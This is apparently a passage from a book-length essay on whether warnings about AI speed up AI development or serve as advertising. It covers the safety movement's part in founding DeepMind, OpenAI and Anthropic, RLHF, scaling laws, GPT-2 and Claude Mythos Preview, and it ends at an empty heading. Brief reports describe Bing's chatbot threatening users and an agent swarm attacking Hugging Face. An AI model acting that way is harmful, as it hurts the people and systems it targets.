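In late September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Many users responded by downloading virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around such blocks. By 30 September, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) studied millions of actions by individual social media users before and after China blocked Instagram. They concluded that sudden censorship can give a large group of people more access to information, because losing something they use every day gives them a reason to learn to evade the censors. A VPN that restores Instagram also opens other banned sites. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based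 Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes new users who came for pictures of pop stars and soon moved on to censored political material.

The Open Technology Fund points out that the users could have downloaded a VPN earlier to visit Twitter or Facebook, but did so only after the Instagram block. Years of bans on those sites had not made them curious enough to bother. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found a similar increase in evasion when the pandemic gave people an urgent reason to look for information. In both cases people evaded censorship to get something in particular, and saw other forbidden material as a result.

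The comparison with AI applies to bans more than to warnings. If a government suddenly took away AI tools that millions of people already used, many would probably look for a way around the ban and might find more dangerous tools. A prohibition on superintelligence would not take anything away from them, because nobody has it yet. It would also be harder to evade, because training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which is much harder to hide than a VPN that anyone can install in a few minutes.

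## Did the AI safety movement help to build the leading AI companies?

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Oliver Habryka writes that the AI safety movement played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thinks that hearing about the danger mostly made people want to build AGI sooner, though he is quite uncertain how things would have gone otherwise. Habryka had spent almost ten years building websites and meeting places for people who worried about AI. He and his colleagues closed their Berkeley offices in 2023, partly because he had begun to suspect that helping these people was bad for the world.

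If he is right, the movement did far more for the technology it feared than Einstein's letter did for the atomic bomb. The claim is easier to check than most of the older ones, because the founders left blog posts, emails and sworn testimony. But a movement can help a company even if its warnings persuade nobody, for example by introducing a founder to a wealthy investor at a conference.

### DeepMind

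Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, tells the early history in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In 2000 a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky made Shane Legg, a young computer scientist from New Zealand, take superintelligence seriously. Ten years later Legg co-founded DeepMind in London.

The talk probably wasn't an AI warning, although it looks like one that led to an AI company. By Hagey's account, Yudkowsky still wanted to bring about superintelligence when he started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that same year, and came to fear it only later. Legg also knew the subject, since around that time he worked for Webmind, a New York start-up that hoped to build a general AI. So the talk is decent evidence that a potency signal can inspire a founder, but poor evidence that a warning can.

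In 2011, about a year after DeepMind was founded, Legg told the forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. At least one of DeepMind's founders therefore believed the warning and kept building AI.

Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Yudkowsky's institute ran the conference, and the investor Peter Thiel was one of the institute's main donors. Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel, whose venture capital fund then made the first large investment in DeepMind, $2.25 million.

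The introduction is well documented, and it probably mattered a lot, because very few investors in 2010 would have listened to a proposal to build AGI. But there is little sign that Thiel's fund invested out of fear. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Hassabis, credits Luke Nosek, a partner at the fund, with championing DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end. According to Shortform (2026), which summarises an interview with Mallaby, Thiel encouraged his partners to make improbable bets like this one. The movement gave DeepMind access to Thiel, and his taste for unfashionable ideas may explain why the fund invested.

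Fear played a clearer part in Elon Musk's investment. In 2012 Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that a rogue AI could follow people there. Musk then invested about $5 million, and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on AI rather than make a profit. In this case a warning did draw money to capabilities work, although it came from Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, the company that received the money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and later a major donor to AI safety, has written that his fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

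These sums were small compared with the reported $650 million that Google paid for DeepMind in 2014. After the sale, DeepMind no longer depended on millionaires who were worried about AI, but they had helped it early on, when their support was hardest to replace.

### OpenAI

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might be impossible to control. This warning reached the people who started OpenAI. Musk recommended the book that August and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the second half of the essay he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser,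 who was running Yudkowsky's institute.

Three months later, on 25 May, Altman emailed Musk. He thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. In June he sent a plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". OpenAI opened in December.

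Altman had accepted the warning and, like the worried builder with a rival, took it as a reason to build.

Many AI researchers had expected warnings to slow the field down. In Metacast's *EP 7*, a podcast transcript on the history of the AI debate, a speaker recalls that between DeepMind's sale and OpenAI's founding, people inside the field either weren't thinking about the risk or felt threatened by outsiders like Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose complaints they thought would be bad for funding.

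Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its mission as a non-profit, and the case went to trial in April 2026. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the jury he had talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone" and had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* adds that he turned to the problem more intently after neither Obama nor Google dealt with it. If his account is accurate, Musk started building AI after his appeals to the authorities failed.

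Musk also gave a more personal explanation. He had asked Larry Page, a Google founder and then a close friend, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for minding. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that this insult is the reason OpenAI exists. He wanted the opposite of Google, and thought that would be an open-source non-profit.

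Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, but the *New York Times* has placed it at Musk's birthday celebrations in the summer of 2015. If the newspaper is right, Altman had already proposed the project when Page insulted Musk.

Musk also had a legal reason to emphasise safety, since his case depended on OpenAI having had a charitable purpose. Lawyers at the trial disputed how much safety had mattered to him, and he acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. According to DW (2026), Altman testified that Musk himself had wanted to control OpenAI. Altman defended OpenAI's for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) judged that the testimony made it hard for any AI leader to claim the moral high ground.

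The emails are better evidence than the testimony because Altman and Musk wrote them before they fell out. But Altman was trying to win over a rich man whose fears about AI were public knowledge, so he had good reason to say he shared them. His blog post is less open to this doubt, because it came before the emails and he wrote it for the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports pre-trial evidence that in 2015 the two men agreed to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. Worry about AI clearly helped to start OpenAI. So did worry about Google, which Musk said had all the money, computers and talent. Ordinary ambition probably played a part too.

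### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman posted that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". His reasons were that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone would discuss the subject, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the post in full.

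Critics of the movement often quote this statement by Altman, and parts of it deserve to be taken seriously. He was present when OpenAI began, so he is a good witness to the decision to start it. His remark about DeepMind is second-hand, but it agrees with what Hagey and others have found. The superlative is hard to accept literally, because Yudkowsky did not invent any of the methods that made modern AI work.

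It is less clear that Altman was describing the effect of warnings. Yudkowsky's readers could have caught his early enthusiasm, or his general conviction that AGI was possible, without accepting his later pessimism. Altman was also needling a critic who had accused his company of endangering everyone. In a follow-up, he suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AGI, because he thought getting AGI soon and gradually was probably the safest course. So he was making the absolute claim and apparently rejecting the net one.

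### Anthropic

Several senior OpenAI researchers left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said the group believed that language models would keep improving with more computing power, but that this would not be enough and somebody also had to make them safe. Anthropic has since described its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety.

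Anthropic's early funding also came from people close to the movement. Tallinn led its first round, of $124 million. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX supplied most of a $580 million round. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, belonged to charitable circles that overlapped with the movement. FTX collapsed in fraud that November. One reader of Habryka's post doubted his account of DeepMind and OpenAI but thought the movement had definitely played a role in Anthropic.

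So the evidence that the safety movement influenced a company is strongest for Anthropic, though the movement may have had a larger effect on the date of AGI through other companies. Anthropic's founders were already building some of the world's most advanced language models at OpenAI, and would presumably have continued there if they hadn't left. Their departure added a competitor, which is Habryka's complaint. He writes that if Anthropic's leaders can't be trusted to be more careful than the rest, the company is just another player in the race.

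Anthropic trained a version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which sped up the field anyway, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. This suggests that the worry of Anthropic's founders was sincere, but that one company's restraint delayed the field very little.

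### Worried people as staff and donors

The movement also supplied the companies with employees. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to the movement, spent years recommending technical safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known safety researchers, left OpenAI in 2021 but afterwards wrote in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, that it still seemed a good place to go for anyone excited by its practical safety work. He thought that even if making AI safe wasn't especially hard, humanity might fail because people did a poor job under pressure. He saw strong safety teams inside the companies as the best protection against that.

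A questioner asked him to imagine that in 100 years his research had turned out to be bad for the world. He replied that even if he tried full-time to advance AI, he would be a small part of that effort, while he was a much larger part of the work on safety. If, to use invented numbers, 10,000 people advance AI and 100 work on making it safe, someone who does a bit of both adds 0.01% to the first group and 1% to the second.

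Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, replied that this way of counting might be wrong. If the movement is broadly correct about AI, then it understands some important things about how the technology will develop that most of the field doesn't. A few people with better ideas could then push AI forward as much as a much larger number of ordinary researchers. Hiring them is more like hiring the physicists who knew that a small bomb was possible than like adding 1% to the payroll. (Barnes went on to found METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and at least one critic now says the same thing about METR.)

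In 2017, Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), a forum discussion of such grants, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that the purpose was to get a board seat and build a relationship, since the money itself was not of much use to OpenAI. He thinks the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy ever made. Karnofsky took the board seat. He is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and joined that company in 2025, so his favourable view of the movement's record is not disinterested.

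### Learning from human feedback

Some of the most useful inventions in modern AI came from people trying to make it safer. Christiano went to OpenAI in 2017 to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. Engineers usually trained a system to score well on a measure they could write down, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by asking people. Someone looks at two pieces of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. After many such choices, a second model learns to predict them by giving each behaviour a score. If the scores are *a* and *b*, it estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first as

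e^a / (e^a + e^b)

so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The engineers then train the original system to earn high scores from the second model. In 2017 Christiano's team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in this way, using about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time. Legg and Dario Amodei were among his co-authors.

Five years later OpenAI used the method, along with training on sample answers, to make its GPT-3 language model follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

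Habryka thinks research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) removed an obstacle to selling AI and may have provoked an arms race between Microsoft and Google. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends the research. Christiano argues that researchers have to try the simple solution before they can learn much about the harder problems, and that many more ambitious safety proposals build on RLHF. He also thinks somebody would have invented it anyway once chatbots became valuable, and that avoiding it would have left people underestimating AI for longer, with a more abrupt change when they realized what AI could do. He compares trying to slow AI down by making it worse at doing what people want to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes will hurt more.

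He guesses that he was among the 100 people who did the most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He estimates that he sped it up by a few tenths of a percent, or perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Habryka replied beneath the post that training on human feedback was almost the only real difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that training on examples of good conversations would have impressed people nearly as much. He added that the public had not realised how good language models were, and would have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared.

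Habryka and Christiano agreed more than they first thought. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano found that estimate reasonable. They still disagreed about how the increase affected the date of AGI, because Habryka thought money attracted by ChatGPT was several times more likely to go directly into AGI research than the average dollar spent on AI.

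In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives weren't good enough to sell. Another participant thought that Microsoft had just trained it badly. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the case is weak evidence either way.

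### Scaling laws

Christiano concedes that there is a better argument against people like him. He thinks any harm came from safety-minded researchers helping to train large language models in the first place.

The obvious example is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues published in January 2020. Four of the ten, including Kaplan and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. The paper found that a model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Each tenfold increase in size therefore cuts the error by about 16%, provided that data and computing power keep up. The pattern held over a huge range of sizes.

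People worried about AI and investors both have good reason to want such a forecast. The formula gave companies a rough estimate of what their money would buy, much as the MAUD report had done for the atomic bomb, and it was a stronger signal of AI's potency than any essay about extinction. GPT-3 appeared four months later, more than 100 times the size of its predecessor.

A group at the Chinese company Baidu saw the pattern before OpenAI's researchers did, and published similar curves for translation, speech and images in 2017. Very few people acted on them, which supports Barnes's point that the believers' contribution may have been to take seriously something anybody could have read.

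### How much sooner?

Habryka's post and Christiano's both prompted people to guess how much time had been lost.

| Who guessed | What they were counting | How much sooner AGI would come |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A reader of Habryka's post | The movement's whole influence | Less than 4 years |
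| Another reader | The same | About 5 years |
| A third reader | The same | Had supposed that others meant 10 to 40 years |

The rows count different things, so estimates of a few days and five years could both be right. Habryka gave only about a 3% chance that the movement had brought AGI forward by more than ten years. None of these people measured anything, and most of them belong to the same small social circle, so the figures show little beyond what insiders believe.

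They don't guess higher mainly because computers keep getting cheaper. To use invented figures, suppose that training some important system costs $100 million today and that the price halves every two years. People who believe in AGI will pay $100 million now. Ordinary investors will risk only $10 million, so they have to wait 6.6 years for the price to fall tenfold. If the price halves every year, they wait 3.3 years. The delay depends on how much more the believers will pay and how fast the price falls. How long the believers have been in business doesn't affect it, unless their earlier work made the price fall faster.

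This is why the reader who guessed less than four years could also accept that the movement had started AGI research as much as ten years early. Without the movement, video games would still have created demand for fast chips, and somebody would eventually have used them to train a very large model. The reader suggested that AGI research would have begun later and then moved faster, because so many easy discoveries would have remained.

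### Who would have built it instead?

Deep learning, the technique behind all these systems, was advancing well before most of the warnings, and several of the field's major developments did not depend on Yudkowsky. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto used it to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid for their tiny company that December, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Facebook opened its own laboratory a year later. In 2017 Google researchers who were mainly trying to improve translation developed the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and its rivals use.

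One of Habryka's readers listed people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hinton, his student Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, and Hassabis. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since he was young. Without Thiel he might have found another investor, taken longer, or joined Google directly.

So the movement probably had more influence over which companies led the field than over whether the field existed. But most other laboratories wanted better search, translation or advertising, while DeepMind and OpenAI said from the start that they were after general intelligence. Although Google invented the transformer, it was OpenAI that kept making language models bigger and then offered one to the public. Some critics add that Anthropic caught up from far behind partly because its founders took very advanced AI more seriously than most researchers did. Without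 these companies, deep learning might well have remained a large, useful industry focused on products like search and translation for several more years.

Defenders of the movement sometimes accept that and still think its influence was worthwhile. One of them expected that AGI would otherwise come from finance, or from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook, which he thought would care less about the danger. Founders who were worried about AI also brought safety work into their companies. DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams when few companies saw a need for one, and Anthropic became a leader in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. After a rough citation search, a forum contributor expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to rank first in that field on almost any definition, followed by OpenAI, with everyone else far behind.

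This is a fair defence, but the companies he preferred did not stay independent of the ones he feared. Google bought DeepMind. OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and much more later. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on controlling superintelligence, then dissolved the team within a year. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained that the company had put products ahead of safety, and moved to Anthropic. Founders can start a company with safety in mind, but they can't guarantee that safety will remain a priority once the company needs billions of dollars.

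Much then depends on how much an early start helps. If the movement made AGI research begin ten years earlier and AGI arrive four years earlier, it also gave people six more years to study imperfect systems before the dangerous ones came. Christiano would count those six years as a benefit, because he expects most useful safety work to happen on systems that are close to posing a risk. Habryka would rather have AGI arrive four years later, because he believes more time improves humanity's chances of survival by a good amount.

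## Do warnings about AI work as advertising?

People worried about AI helped start companies that now publish their own warnings, and critics suspect a commercial reason. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that "existential risk" already serves as Anthropic's marketing department.

Critics charge that when a company says its product might cause a catastrophe, people conclude that the product must be extraordinarily powerful, and this attracts customers, staff and investors who would otherwise have stayed away. Many add that the company gives the warning for this reason. But whether a warning helps the company and whether the company believes it are separate questions. A locksmith may sincerely fear burglars and still sell more locks by talking about them.

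### Criti-hype

In his February 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Such critics accept a company's account of how completely its technology will change the world, but call the change bad instead of good. Vinsel called their fears "wishful worries", a phrase he borrowed from the historian David Brock, meaning problems that it would be nice to have.

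Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps promoting to Meta's investors. If Meta's technology really could make people buy things, advertisers would pay a great deal for it, so critics who insist that it can are helping Meta sell advertising.

Vinsel mostly criticized professors and journalists, who have no shares to sell. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply a similar criticism to AI in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In an interview with KQED, they described AI's boosters and its "doomers" as flip sides of the same coin. In their view, both groups treat immensely powerful AI as inevitable and distract people from asking whether today's products work and whom they hurt.

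Bender and Hanna also doubt that the doomers mean it. Eye magazine quotes them as saying that people who cared about humanity's future would be trying to build political support for cutting carbon emissions. Instead, Bender and Hanna see a reckless rush towards larger models that use more energy. This is a reasonable criticism of people who train large models, but it doesn't apply to campaigners who want the training to stop. The book and Vinsel's essay both argue from examples and incentives, so we have to look at what happened after particular warnings to find out whether alarm brings in business.

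### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of plausible prose. Its best-known sample, which OpenAI had picked from ten attempts, was a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The company warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, so it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released only a version with less than a tenth of the parameters.

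Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the result hard to reproduce.

Several people tried to reproduce GPT-2 anyway. That June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained his own version of the full model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others, and his model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a version of the same size. They told *Wired* they had used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google had given them for free. OpenAI said that month it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

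These attempts are weak evidence of how much interest the warning aroused. Nobody would have spent $50,000 copying GPT-2 if OpenAI had let people download it. Large companies were also developing large language models without encouragement from OpenAI, and in August Nvidia announced one with 8.3 billion parameters.

OpenAI released the full model in November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding it was protecting little by then, because OpenAI had already published a half-sized version that wrote almost as credibly. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the smaller version's 6.72.

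OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 could not have won it many customers, since the company had no language model to sell until June 2020. The warning might have attracted investors, and Microsoft did invest $1 billion five months later. But an internal Microsoft email from June 2019, made public in an antitrust case against Google, suggests another reason for the investment. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told his superiors that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training large language models, which Microsoft could not easily match. Rivalry with Google gave Microsoft enough reason to invest, whether or not anyone there thought GPT-2 was dangerous.

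### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company fired him in April 2024. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, free online. In it he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", based on extending the exponential growth in computing power and the efficiency of training methods between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected AI systems to then speed up AI research themselves. He warned that nobody yet knew how to control such systems reliably, and that China could easily steal them.

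The same month, he announced an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion and had made 47% after fees in the first half of that year.

Aschenbrenner had published a warning, and investors had given him money to bet on the technology, which is close to what the critics describe. But his essays also forecast that companies would build enormous data centres, which would need chips and electricity on a scale few people had imagined. An investor who believed this could buy shares in chipmakers and power companies. The chapter about losing control of superintelligence was much less useful for choosing shares, so he might have raised as much money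 without it. Friedman and Gross were also already investing in AI, so they were not the dismissive but capable listeners whom a warning is most likely to convert.

Most of this money probably did not go to people who build AI. When a fund buys Nvidia shares on the stock exchange, it pays whoever sold them. The purchase can push up the share price, and a high price makes it easier for a company to raise capital, but $1.5 billion was less than 0.04% of Nvidia's market value that August. Start-ups do receive the money the fund invests in them, and the *Journal* named Anthropic as one of these start-ups.

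### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Mosk, access went instead to twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, and more than 40 other organisations that the company did not name. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for defensive work and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Within ten days, the chair of the Federal Reserve had warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model, and the governor of the Bank of England had said that it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

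This was good publicity for the model. Several of the world's largest technology companies got to try it for free when hardly anyone else could use it, and central bankers publicized how powerful it was. But Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model.

People who call a warning hype usually mean that it is exaggerated, and outsiders could check whether this one was. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports its tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one kind of test, a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of a person's work. Mythos Preview was the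 first model to finish, and did so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. The model also got stuck in a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. A newer version later completed all the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

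Exploiting a known flaw and finding a new one are different skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of exploitation, and puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Large companies reported more than three times as many serious flaws in May as in a typical month of 2025, but they had a lot of free credit to spend on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, which is unusually well-checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their leader saw no evidence that it did better than the tools they already had.

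So Anthropic was largely right about exploiting flaws but may have overstated the advance in finding them. This is a better answer to the accusation of hype than to that of advertising, because an accurate warning can also attract customers. Mosk measured what companies did with access to the model, but nobody has measured how many new customers the announcement brought in.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

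On 12 September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, Dario Amodei published an essay saying that AI companies had to slow down. His reasons were that AI had started to help build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he wrote that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Coming from the head of a company that makes such agents, this warning is also a very strong signal of their potency.

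Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, with desks, passes and company computers, and to let them publish unfavourable findings. He also wanted the leading companies to agree on limits, which would require an exemption from antitrust law. He wanted democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae points out that he did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone.

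Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* argues that none of Amodei's proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic, because its existing models were already good enough for most business customers. It adds that a pause might even help the company if it also held back the open-source rivals that were undercutting its prices.

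The same article calls it unusual for people in a company to voice such fears while seeking investors. Frightened politicians might freeze data centre construction, and the company could face enormous lawsuits if the warnings came true. Amodei told CBS News (*Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*) that the industry had "lied" about the risks for too long. If he is right and companies have been playing down the danger, they can't generally have believed that talking about it was good advertising.

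Amodei also hadn't taken up the subject just for the share offering. Quartz had already described an essay he wrote in January as partly a positioning statement, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He warns about AI every few months, so one of his warnings would eventually come just before a share offering.

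The offering went well, but it is hard to see the essay's influence on it. Reports had already said before the essay that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of about $2 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers still thought a fair value might be as high as $2 trillion. They cut their estimate to about $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and cut it again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Two weeks later Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above its original proposed range of $70 to $78, and they ended their first day at about $97. Investors seem to have responded to the company's finances and the market, though the essay could have had a smaller effect that these figures don't show.

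The prospectus warned buyers that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee it. Companies have a legal reason to include such warnings. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia quoted in the *Hindustan Times* article, says that proper disclosure limits a company's liability for fraud if a disaster occurs. A warning in a prospectus is therefore poor evidence that a company either fears AI or is trying to promote it.

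### Share prices after the essay

Anthropic had no public share price in September, but its suppliers and competitors did. The essay came out on Saturday. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) and Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, give these changes for the Monday morning:

| Companies | Change in early trading, 14 September 2026 |
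|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia −3.2%, AMD −5%, Intel −5.6%, Marvell −6.3% |
| Builders of large data centres | Amazon −1.6%, Meta +1.4%, Microsoft +1.6%, Alphabet almost +2% |
| Business software | Workday +3.2%, Adobe +3.6%, ServiceNow +3.8% |
| The S&P 500 index | −0.6% |

Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, had an explanation for the split between chipmakers and their customers. If AI progress slowed, he said, companies such as Microsoft could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they had, while the chipmakers would lose orders. A slower pace was also good news for software companies, which had been suffering from the fear that AI would replace their products.

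Cybersecurity shares also rose, including those of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners for Mythos Preview. Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure* attributes the rise to the executives' warnings about AI-driven attacks. If so, the warnings did work as advertising, but for companies that sell protection against such attacks.

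Other things were happening that day. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year American government debt had touched 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Economists try to deal with this through event studies, which compare a share's movement in a short period with what they would expect from the movement of the whole market. Nvidia fell by 3.15% on the day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*, and the S&P 500 closed 0.5% lower. Suppose that Nvidia's shares normally move twice as far as the market. They should then have fallen by 1%, which leaves 2.15 percentage points for the essay to explain. But if they normally stray from the expected figure by about 2 points a day, this was a fairly ordinary Monday. (IBTimes Australia adds that Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment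 of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so the fall doesn't seem to have reflected any quarrel between the two.)

Even a large and certain effect would be hard to interpret, because Amodei warned of danger and called for a slowdown in the same essay. Investors in chipmakers may have reacted only to the call for a slowdown.

Nobody appears to have published a proper event study of share prices, funding or product use after warnings about AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) comes nearest, with an event study of new model releases. Shares that tend to rise and fall with AI earned higher returns than other shares, and the gap was wider around release dates, although much of it built up gradually at other times. This suggests that investors respond to new products, but it isn't evidence of how they respond to warnings about them.

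*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 by subject, and tests whether shares that are sensitive to each kind of news earn different average returns. The results vary by subject. In one category, where more news tended to mean clearer policy, the sensitive shares earned more. The paper suggests that investors wanted compensation for holding shares that do badly when policy is uncertain. But average returns over ten years can't show whether a particular warning brought money into AI or drove it away.

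### Jensen Huang's complaint

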